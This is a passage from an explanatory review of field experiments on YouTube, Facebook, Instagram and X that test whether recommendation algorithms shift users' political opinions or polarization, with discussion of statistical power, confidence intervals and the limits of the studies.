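The researchers averaged the policy answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Depending on the experiment, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 between the two feeds if it existed. On the gun-control index, a change of 0.04 would result if 16% of participants moved one step on every five-point question.

Ten of the twelve comparisons between feeds showed no detectable effect on policy opinions. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% confidence interval ended at 0.04, which rules out a much larger effect. Both exceptions were in the YouGov experiment on the minimum wage, where the slanted feed moved conservatives 0.03 further to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the Mechanical Turk experiment on the same issue,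 so they may not be robust. But both remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the paper's summary, that slanted recommendations had "no detectable polarizing effects", is a little too strong.

The researchers also measured affective polarization, using feeling thermometers and questions such as how comfortable people would be having close friends from the other party. They found no consistent effect on affective polarization or on trust in the media.

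One comparison did show an effect on opinions. Among moderates with the slanted feed, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With the balanced feed, there was no discernible difference. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their experiments could have detected an effect of the algorithm if there had been one. They report that the estimated effects of the opening video were up to two or three times the smallest feed effect they could reliably detect.

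However, the comparisons differ in how much viewing they changed. The middle column below follows from the formula above and assumes random clicking.

| Comparison | Videos out of five that switch sides | Effect on policy opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted feed or balanced feed | 0.5 | Detected in two of twelve comparisons |
| Conservative or liberal opening video, balanced feed | 1 | Not discernible |
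| Conservative or liberal opening video, slanted feed | 1.9 | Slight |

The choice of feed switched only about half a video per person, a quarter as many as the choice of opening video did under the slanted feed. If opinions move in proportion to the number of videos switched, the feed should have had about a quarter of the opening video's effect. A quarter of an effect two or three times the detectable minimum is too small to detect. Finding no effect of the feed is therefore roughly what one would expect even if slanted videos persuade people a little. This calculation is rough, but it means the experiments are better evidence about small changes in a feed than about how persuasive the videos are.

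The rabbit-hole experiment avoids this problem because participants could not choose videos outside their assigned sequence. Sequences that became increasingly extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout, either for moderates or for people who already held strong views. Moderates did move modestly towards the side they were assigned to watch. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, and this share did not differ between the two kinds of sequence.

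### Who has to prove what

Liu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that they have shifted "the burden of proof" to those who claim that algorithms polarize people. They argue that if recommendations were as powerful as Zeynep Tufekci suggested, people who got mostly gun-rights videos should have moved substantially towards gun rights. They write that the evidence suggests polarization by recommenders "is not everywhere", but doesn't show that it "cannot be found anywhere".

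The researchers raise most of the objections to this argument themselves. The obvious one is that 23 minutes is a short time, and they reply that other persuasion experiments are far shorter. Their review of ten years of comparable experiments in the same journal found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and one study they cite changed attitudes to immigration and welfare with videos averaging 52 seconds. This is a good answer to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to have any effect, but it doesn't address the worry that small effects add up. Andrew Guess, one of the study's leaders, told Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, that they can rule out "modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term", but that going further might require assumptions about how persuasion decays.

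Such assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose each session moves a person by δ and a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next session. After many sessions the total approaches

δ / (1 − r)

A change of δ = 0.01 is too small for these experiments to detect reliably, but the total is 0.02 if half the change survives each time and 0.2 if 95% does, which would be a large change of opinion. In the two earlier Mechanical Turk experiments, the team surveyed participants a third time about a week after the session. Those answers might have helped to estimate r, but as of 2023 the team had not analysed them because the immediate effects were so small.

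Another objection is that the participants were paid. People who watch five political videos for a couple of dollars may differ from people who watch them for fun, who are the ones at risk. The gun-control sample was also 59% liberal and 30% conservative. Liu and colleagues can point out that the YouGov sample came from a different pool and that participants chose their own videos. But participants could only choose among videos on the assigned issue. When the team followed ten randomly selected chains of real YouTube recommendations from a minimum-wage video, all ten had gone off topic within five steps, to subjects such as steak and the life of Queen Elizabeth. The experimental feed was therefore much more political than the real one, which if anything should have made an effect easier to find.

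Opinions about guns may also be too settled to change. The researchers chose the minimum wage as a second issue partly because it divides the parties less, and the feed had detectable effects only on that issue. They accept that opinions on less prominent issues might be easier to change. They avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, although these are among the subjects that worry critics most.

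Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the recommendations were not personalized. They depended on the current video and the assigned feed, and the recommender was not retrained on the participant's behaviour, so the experiment left out most of the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues reply that their results remain informative if personalization mainly reorders the same kinds of recommendation. That is plausible for YouTube, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues found, using bots, that its recommendations were more moderate than heavy partisans' own choices. That assumption wouldn't hold for a recommender that had learned which videos persuade a particular person.

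A small group of viewers could also be susceptible without moving the average much. If 1% of viewers moved by half the length of the scale, the average would move by only 0.005. The researchers looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but susceptibility may depend on other traits.

### Nudging real accounts towards news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the recommendations on people's own accounts while personalization ran as usual. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users through YouGov between November 2022 and January 2023 and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks. The analysis covers the 1,188 who watched enough videos.

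For the first week, the extension only recorded. In the second and third weeks, it played news videos for 430 of the participants, one every ten minutes in a hidden tab while their browser was open. YouTube counted these videos in their history. The videos came from 39 outlets that an independent rater considered reliable, and out of every four, one leaned left, two were centrist and one leaned right. Another 422 people saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and 336 got no intervention.

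| Group with hidden news videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the untreated group, news made up 3.6% of viewing during the second and third weeks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Yu and colleagues estimate that the hidden videos led people to watch about one extra news video on each day they used YouTube. The extra news did not drive these people away, since they used YouTube on slightly more days than the untreated group. The banner reminding people that news is good for them had no detectable effect.

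Very conservative participants' recommendations and viewing also became less right-leaning after the intervention. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), their average recommendation moved from 0.35 to 0.24, and the average video they watched moved from 0.59 to 0.46. Both before and after, the videos they chose were on average well to the right of what YouTube recommended.

At the end of the third week, Yu and colleagues asked participants about affective polarization, political participation, support for democratic norms and whether various claims were true. They found no relationship between the answers and how much news participants had watched. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because participants partly chose how much news to watch. Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly would have avoided that problem. Yu and colleagues also point out that two weeks may be too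 short for effects on attitudes to build up.

Results from the fourth week suggest that two weeks of news may not have made people want more of it. The hidden videos had stopped by then, and news's share of viewing fell by more than half even though it was still 19% of recommendations. However, news viewing stayed above its starting level, and for most participants the week fell at Christmas or New Year, when people may want something lighter.

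Liu's experiments made political viewing more one-sided and Yu's made it more balanced. In both cases people watched what they were shown and their opinions hardly changed, a pattern that also appears in experiments on Facebook. A change in someone's feed, or even in their viewing, therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of a change in their beliefs. But the changes in viewing were small, about half a video in one study and at most about fourteen mainstream news videos in the other, so the results are better evidence that opinions change slowly than that they don't change.

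### Months of exposure

A longer field experiment suggests that opinions do change. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks, with $20 for correct answers about the creators' non-political videos. People who got the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or 55 to 75 in total.

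Around the election, people who had followed the progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than people paid to follow creators who avoided politics. Part of the gap arose because the comparison group became more conservative, which Chmel and colleagues attribute to heavier use of social media at a time when right-leaning content was doing well. The effect on policy views had weakened by January, but those who had followed the progressive creators were still about 10 percentage points more likely to direct a donation to a liberal cause over a conservative one.

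Because the researchers picked the creators, the experiment shows what sustained viewing can do but not what a recommender would do on its own. Months of watching progressive creators did not significantly change the political mix of everything else that participants saw on social media. This is one piece of evidence against a feedback loop in which the platforms' algorithms respond to new viewing by supplying much more of the same.

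There is much less evidence on people who become extreme. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose scores had risen unusually far with those of 286 people whose scores had changed by closer to the average amount. The videos watched by the first group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than those watched by the second.

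Nobody randomly assigned these videos, so people who were already becoming angrier may have sought them out. The cut-off for an unusual rise was one standard deviation above the average, which would pick out a similar share of people even if all the changes were survey noise. The angry language in the 52 people's viewing also fell by roughly 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the comparison group, which doesn't fit a rabbit hole. Chandio and Nithyanand also found signs that creators popular with the 52 people responded to their audience's appetite for anger as well as feeding it. Liu's experiment couldn't capture that response because it only rearranged existing videos.

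## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers testing YouTube's recommendations had to build a copy of the site or use a browser extension, because changing the ranking inside the real app requires the company's help. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided that help in 2020. A team of academics and Meta employees altered the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Americans for three months around that year's presidential election, and surveyed them about politics before and after the vote.

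### Who controlled what

Researchers at Meta started the project with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who picked 15 more academics. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the project's announcement of its results, describes the terms of the collaboration. The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not suppress findings. The lead academics made the final decisions about the research and the text. They took no money from Meta and publicly filed their analysis plans before they had the data, which made it hard to choose an analysis afterwards for its convenient result.

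Meta still had a lot of practical control. It placed the recruitment invitations, changed the feeds and supplied the software that labelled posts as political or uncivil. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison served as the project's outside observer. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), he called the studies rigorous and ethical but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

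### Three changes to the feed

The team's three feed experiments, published in July 2023, ran from late September to late December 2020, each with about 23,000 participants on Facebook. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of them. The first gave the treated group a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. This experiment also ran on Instagram, with about 21,000 people. The second, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed reshared posts, which are posts that a friend, Page or group passes on from someone else, from the treated group's feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran the third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They ranked all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the participant's politics lower in the feed, including posts that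 had nothing to do with politics.

The team used a Facebook classifier that predicts each user's political leaning on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Pages and groups got the average score of their audience. A source at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and one at 0.6 or above as conservative. "Like-minded" sources lean the same way as the participant, and "cross-cutting" sources lean the other way.

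| Facebook | Ordinary feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Like-minded sources pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views of like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Views of cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Change in untrustworthy sources' share | | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Change in time on Facebook | | −21% | −5% | Not significant |
| Change in affective polarization | | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

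The time figures for the chronological feed and the feed without reshares are calculated from comparisons with the average American user. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than that average, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, a drop of about a fifth. (Iyer's primer gives the drop as 73%, apparently a misreading of the same numbers.) Over the whole study, people with a chronological feed also spent an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube, so part of the time Meta lost went to other companies' recommenders.

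The chronological feed had mixed effects on the quality of the content users saw. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. On Instagram, most of the changes were smaller, and incivility did not fall.

Ranking also explains little of why people on Facebook see mostly their own side. Like-minded sources still supplied 48.1% of what people saw when ranking was switched off, and the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting views was 2.6 to 1 with or without ranking. The algorithm favoured both kinds of partisan source over those in the middle, and the rest of the imbalance came from the friends, Pages and groups people were already connected to. An algorithm may have suggested some of those connections in earlier years.

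Removing reshares cut the political news in participants' feeds by more than half. It also reduced their knowledge of current events, since people find a lot of legitimate news, as well as dubious news, through reshares.

Nyhan's experiment changed exposure to like-minded sources the most. On a typical day, the average person in the control group viewed 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the treated group. Posts from politically mixed sources filled most of the gap, and cross-cutting posts filled a smaller part. Treated participants were somewhat more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they saw, and somewhat less likely to react to any given cross-cutting post.

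None of the three experiments detectably changed issue polarization or affective polarization, and other political attitudes barely shifted. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (*Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023)). Stroud and Tucker were more guarded, saying they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed and that one possible reason was that three months was too short.

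People spent about 26% longer on the ordinary feed than on the chronological one, with no detectable change in their politics over the three months. This looks like a gain from tailoring rather than steering. But the surveys covered politics, not whether people had acquired new tastes in other kinds of content.

### What an estimate near zero rules out

Random assignment never produces two identical groups, so every estimate comes with some error. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly

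estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. An interval from −0.05 to +0.05 SD is compatible with no effect or a small effect in either direction, but hard to reconcile with a large one. An interval from −0.5 to +0.5 SD also contains zero, but we learn almost nothing from it. Both results count as "no significant effect", so the width of the interval is needed to tell them apart.

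Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, with effects larger than about 0.1 SD ruled out. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.111). If anything, people who saw less from their own side became slightly more consistent, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither were any of the 272 comparisons within subgroups.

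An effect of 0.1 SD would equal nearly five years of average growth in affective polarization in the United States. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which reports another experiment in the same project, cites an estimate that this growth has averaged 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The interval therefore excludes a dramatic effect, but it does not exclude one that many people would care about.

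That interval is wide partly because Nyhan and colleagues weighted the participants to resemble Facebook's whole user base, which adds uncertainty. Without that weighting, the smallest effect on affective polarization that the experiment could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, slightly less than the national increase in a year. The null result is therefore very precise for the people who took part, but they were unusual. Of the 14.6 million users to whom Facebook advertised the project, 1.3% agreed to take part, and they were heavier users than average.

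The project's deactivation experiment is harder to interpret. Its leaders, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then both economists at Stanford, offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. According to Iyer, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.062 to almost exactly zero. On its own, this result is just significant at the 5% level, but it is not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes, and the researchers reported no significant effect. But the interval ranges from no effect to a reduction equal to three years' growth in national polarization, and most of it is consistent with Facebook increasing polarization somewhat.

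In the advertising experiment, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's feeds for the same six weeks. Their confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on either kind of polarization. The average Facebook user in the control group saw only 23 political ads a week, mostly from the party they already supported. The presidential ads were most often for fundraising.

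### Segregated news, unchanged opinions

Another finding from the same batch of papers seems to point the other way. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues studied the political news that 208 million American Facebook users saw between September 2020 and February 2021, and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different news.

Their segregation index starts from the share of each news source's audience that is conservative. It averages that share over everything conservatives saw, averages it again over everything liberals saw, and subtracts:

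S = conservative share of the audience for conservatives' news − conservative share of the audience for liberals' news

The index S would be 0 if everyone read the same news and 1 if the two sides never shared a source. If there were two outlets of equal size, one with an audience that is 80% conservative and the other with an audience that is 80% liberal, a conservative's average news item would have an audience that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% conservative, and a liberal's would have one that is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% conservative. S is the difference, 0.36. González-Bailón and colleagues measured about 0.35 for Facebook, so Facebook was about as segregated as this example.

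They also compared the people who could have seen a story (because a friend, Page or group of theirs had posted it), the people who saw it, and the people who clicked on or reacted to it. Segregation increased at each step. They attribute the increase to the algorithm and users' behaviour together, since what people see depends on both. Stories from Pages and groups had more segregated audiences than stories from friends. Far more stories had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one, and 97% of the widely shared political stories that Meta's fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers.

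These findings are consistent with the null results. A segregation index describes who reads what. It could be close to 1 even if news had no effect on opinion, for example if conservatives and liberals had all made up their minds years ago and now picked the news that suited them. Segregated reading can be a result of polarization as well as a cause of it, and an experiment is needed to distinguish the two.

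Political news is also a small part of Facebook. Posts linking to political news stories made up 3.9% of what American users saw. Nyhan and colleagues found that explicitly political content of all kinds made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) reports that even among posts from the public Pages and groups people choose to follow, only about 18% are political.

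This also means that Nyhan's experiment removed much less political content than its total of 51 like-minded posts a day suggests. If 6.9% of those posts were political, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the participants saw more political content than most users. Still, the experiment tested the removal of only a few political posts a day from people who could also hear about politics from television, friends and other apps.

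### The emergency measures of November 2020

During the experiments, Meta changed the ordinary feed that the team was using as its comparison. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud and similar material. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, Science, 2024) argued that readers had therefore drawn the wrong lesson from the chronological feed experiment.

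Guess and colleagues had reported that Facebook's ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which makes Facebook's algorithm look like a filter against misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues replied that a good part of the difference might have come from temporary measures. They used a separate dataset from Meta, which counts views of news links over the year around the election. The untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than usual from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that overlaps with more than half of the experiment.

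By a crude calculation, correcting for the measures makes the difference between the feeds much smaller but does not reverse it. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the control group's feed by 24% for the whole three months, then without them the ordinary feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. However, the measures were not in force for the whole period, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Election rumours were probably also surging in November, in which case the measures cut untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

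Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison had always been with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, that the original paper had warned about this, and that their overall conclusions stood. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, that it had been open about the measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News (*Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*). Science published an editorial alongside the exchange but did not consider a correction necessary, according to a summary on Slashdot (*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

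Bagchi and colleagues worry that a platform could clean up its feed because researchers are watching, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so. The company can change its algorithm partway through a study without telling anyone, even though the academics must register their plans in advance.

The criticism is mainly about exposure to misinformation and bears only indirectly on the polarization results. The attitude surveys went out after the election, while the measures were in force, so people on the "ordinary" feed had spent weeks with a version that contained unusually few untrustworthy posts. If such posts polarize people, the experiment would have missed some of the harm that the normal algorithm does. The objection applies less to Nyhan's experiment, which kept the ranked feed in both groups and changed only the weight of like-minded sources.

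In a newer experiment from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had been seeing the most of it. This makes it less likely that the emergency measures hid a large effect.

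This experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it ran at the same time and on the same cleaned-up platform. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), lists this and several other reservations in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026). On Facebook, the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day. It covered only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. Misleading material that nobody flags can matter more. Rizoiu cites an estimate that, for COVID vaccines, it had 46 times the total impact of flagged material. Nobody can repeat the experiment in the United States today, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025.

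### Friends who kept the ordinary feed

Treated and untreated users in the 2020 experiments affected one another, a problem that statisticians call "interference" and that Pappalardo and colleagues stress as a weakness of experiments on social networks. Users in the chronological group still saw posts that friends had reshared because the algorithm had put them at the top of the friends' feeds.

If Facebook switched the whole country to a chronological feed, the effect on each person would be roughly the effect of changing their own feed plus the effect of changing everybody else's. The experiments measured only the first, because a few thousand treated people were scattered among more than 200 million untreated ones.

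The indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nationwide Facebook experiment in which users could tell their friends that they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 among their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

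Researchers can get closer to a + b by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have long tested their own products this way, whereas the academic collaboration with Meta assigned people individually. Assigning clusters still wouldn't capture changes in what politicians and journalists post.

Interference between users is probably the most serious objection to drawing conclusions about society from the 2020 experiments. It means a platform-wide change could have a larger effect than the one measured, but it is not evidence that the effect is larger. People copy friends they see voting, but whether dislike of the other party spreads in the same way, and how strongly, is a separate empirical question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think interference usually biases estimates towards zero, though they accept that the error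 can go the other way.

The reshares experiment offers a little evidence on this. It removed reshared posts, one of the main ways other people's algorithms affect what a person sees, and polarization still didn't change. But participants kept their own ranked feeds, so no experiment in the project removed both reshares and algorithmic ranking at once.

### Three months, and minds already made up

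The experiments were too short to settle the question. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year. Even if Facebook's feed caused all of that growth, which is implausible, shielding someone from it for three months would prevent an increase of only about 0.005 SD. Nyhan's experiment was very large, but it could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.019 SD, so it would have missed this one.

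The calculation assumes that an altered feed stops people from polarizing further but doesn't reverse the polarization that has already happened. If attitudes depended mostly on what people had seen recently, three months would have been long enough to change them, so the experiments are evidence against that view. They provide much less evidence about whether effects accumulate slowly, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that removing an algorithm cannot reveal lasting effects of earlier exposure. Nyhan and colleagues make a similar concession about years of prior use, though they checked whether the effect differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook and found no sign that it did.

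The team also removed like-minded content instead of adding it, for ethical reasons, and adding more might do harm that removal doesn't repair.

Another common objection is that hardly anyone was open to persuasion in the autumn of 2020, because people had been forming opinions of Donald Trump for years. That is plausible for feelings about the candidates, and it would mean that the results apply less well to quieter times or newer issues. But voting plans were not completely fixed. In the deactivation experiment, about 20% of the control group reported a vote that differed from the one they had planned about six weeks earlier.

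### Adding the other side's news

An earlier Facebook experiment, which didn't need Meta's cooperation, did change how people felt about their political opponents. Ro'ee Levy, who later worked on the advertising experiment, published it in 2021 as *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. In early 2018, Levy recruited more than 37,000 American Facebook users and randomly assigned them to be offered subscriptions to conservative news outlets, subscriptions to liberal ones, or no subscriptions. Those who accepted then got the outlets' posts in their normal feeds.

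The offers changed which news sites people visited, in the expected direction. About two months later, people whom Levy had offered outlets from the other side were less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own. Their opinions on policy hadn't changed, so the offers affected affective polarization but not issue polarization.

Differences between Levy's treatment and Nyhan's could explain the different results. Levy added political news from the other side's newspapers, which people had agreed to receive. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts of every kind from their own side, including posts by friends, and mostly neutral material took their place. Levy's trial also took place well away from a presidential election.

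The two results may not disagree. Levy's effect was about 0.03 SD, the same size as the deactivation estimate and about what Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) achieved in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by changing which posts people saw. Nyhan's weighted estimates can't rule out an effect of that size, although the unweighted ones probably would have detected it. Effects on affective polarization of around 0.03 SD seem to be roughly what to expect from a few months of altered social media, and many experiments are too small to detect them.

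Levy also found that when people had subscribed to outlets from both sides, Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show them posts from the side they opposed, which worked against the treatment. In the chronological feed experiment, by contrast, ranking slightly raised the share of cross-cutting sources. These results are compatible because Levy looked at news outlets, while the 2020 figures cover everything, including friends and hobby groups. An algorithm could easily demote the opposing side's newspapers and still promote a relative who posts often and votes for the other party.

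Predicted engagement could explain why the algorithm would demote the newspapers. Nyhan's participants were less likely to react to cross-cutting posts once they saw more of them, and a system that ranks by predicted engagement will then show fewer. This ranking responds to users' existing behavior and doesn't have to make anyone more partisan, but in Levy's experiment it also meant that people saw less of the news that had been softening their view of the other side.

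## Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took people who had used a ranked feed for years and switched it off for three months, so they couldn't show what happens when someone starts using one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on X in summer 2023. Switching the algorithm on shifted people's political opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back.

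### Two experiments in one

X gives every user two tabs. "For you" is the algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reorders the rest, and "Following" is chronological. Because anyone can choose either tab, Gauthier and colleagues could pay people to stay on one without X's cooperation.

Through YouGov, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

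They analysed the two starting groups separately. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the difference between those who switched and those who stayed is the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on, percentage points (95% interval) | Algorithm turned off |
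|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Puts Republican issues among top priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime.

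Turning the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), about as large as the liberal shift Chmel and colleagues got by having people follow five progressive creators for months. Turning the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not quite significant, and changed the index by only 0.02 SD. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarization.

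### What the algorithm put in the feed

Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm strongly favoured popular posts. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. This is consistent with a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), in which users with a chronological feed spread their retweets more evenly across the prominent accounts they already followed.

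| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm increased conservative posts more than liberal ones, and users' opinions moved to the right, even though liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. This is possible partly because the averages combine very different feeds. Democrats made up 46% of the sample, and conservative posts were less than a tenth of the political posts they saw. Among Republicans and independents, conservative posts were more than half of the political posts in each tab.

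The biggest change was that people who switched to the algorithm saw fewer than half as many posts from news organizations. They also saw more from activists. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so the shift in opinion might be due as much to seeing less news as to seeing more conservative posts.

### Why switching off can leave no trace

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. They had permission to look up the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among those who began on the chronological feed, the measure of following conservative accounts rose from 8.0% to 11.7% when they switched to the algorithm. Conservative activists accounted for the entire increase in followed activists. Participants' following of liberal accounts or news outlets didn't increase significantly.

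When the algorithmic feed leads a user to follow an account, the follow still affects what she sees after she switches feeds. For example, if she follows an activist whose posts she saw on the "For you" tab, those posts will still be there when she goes back to the "Following" tab, because that tab shows whatever she follows.

The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological tabs of people they had switched to the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in those tabs than in the chronological tabs of people who had never switched. The share differed by only about 3 points between the same user's two tabs. The new follows therefore seem to have changed people's feeds more than the ranking did, although the estimate comes from the small group who ran the extension at the end.

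A simple model shows what follows from this. Let r be the part of the algorithm's effect on opinion that lasts only while the algorithm is ranking the feed, and f the part that stays with the user afterwards. Then

effect of turning on = r + f

effect of turning off = −r

An experiment that only turns the algorithm off measures r, however large f may be. With the estimates from X, r is about zero and f about 0.12 SD. The Meta team's null result therefore doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had no effect on its users' politics. It is what one would expect if the algorithm had never affected them, and also if it had affected them years earlier in a way that lasted. (Nor is it evidence that Facebook's algorithm *did* have such an effect.)

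If the model is right, people who have recently used the algorithm should hold similar opinions whichever feed they are on now, and their opinions should differ from those of people who have stayed off it. The raw averages fit this well.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
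| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

People chose their original feed, so the comparison between the top two rows and the bottom two is not randomized. Still, it is suggestive that seven weeks on the algorithm made the second group look like people who had used it all along.

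Follow lists could explain a lasting effect, but opinions can also last without further exposure. If a post persuades someone that a prosecution is unfair, they may go on believing it after the posts stop. The experiment didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so it doesn't show how much of f comes from follows and how much from opinions that last on their own.

The evidence that the effects persist is also indirect, because nobody in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back again. The researchers inferred from two different groups of people that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", in the words of the press summary on Nature Asia. A third stage, in which the newly switched users returned to the chronological feed for another seven weeks, would have tested this directly.

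### How well the finding holds up

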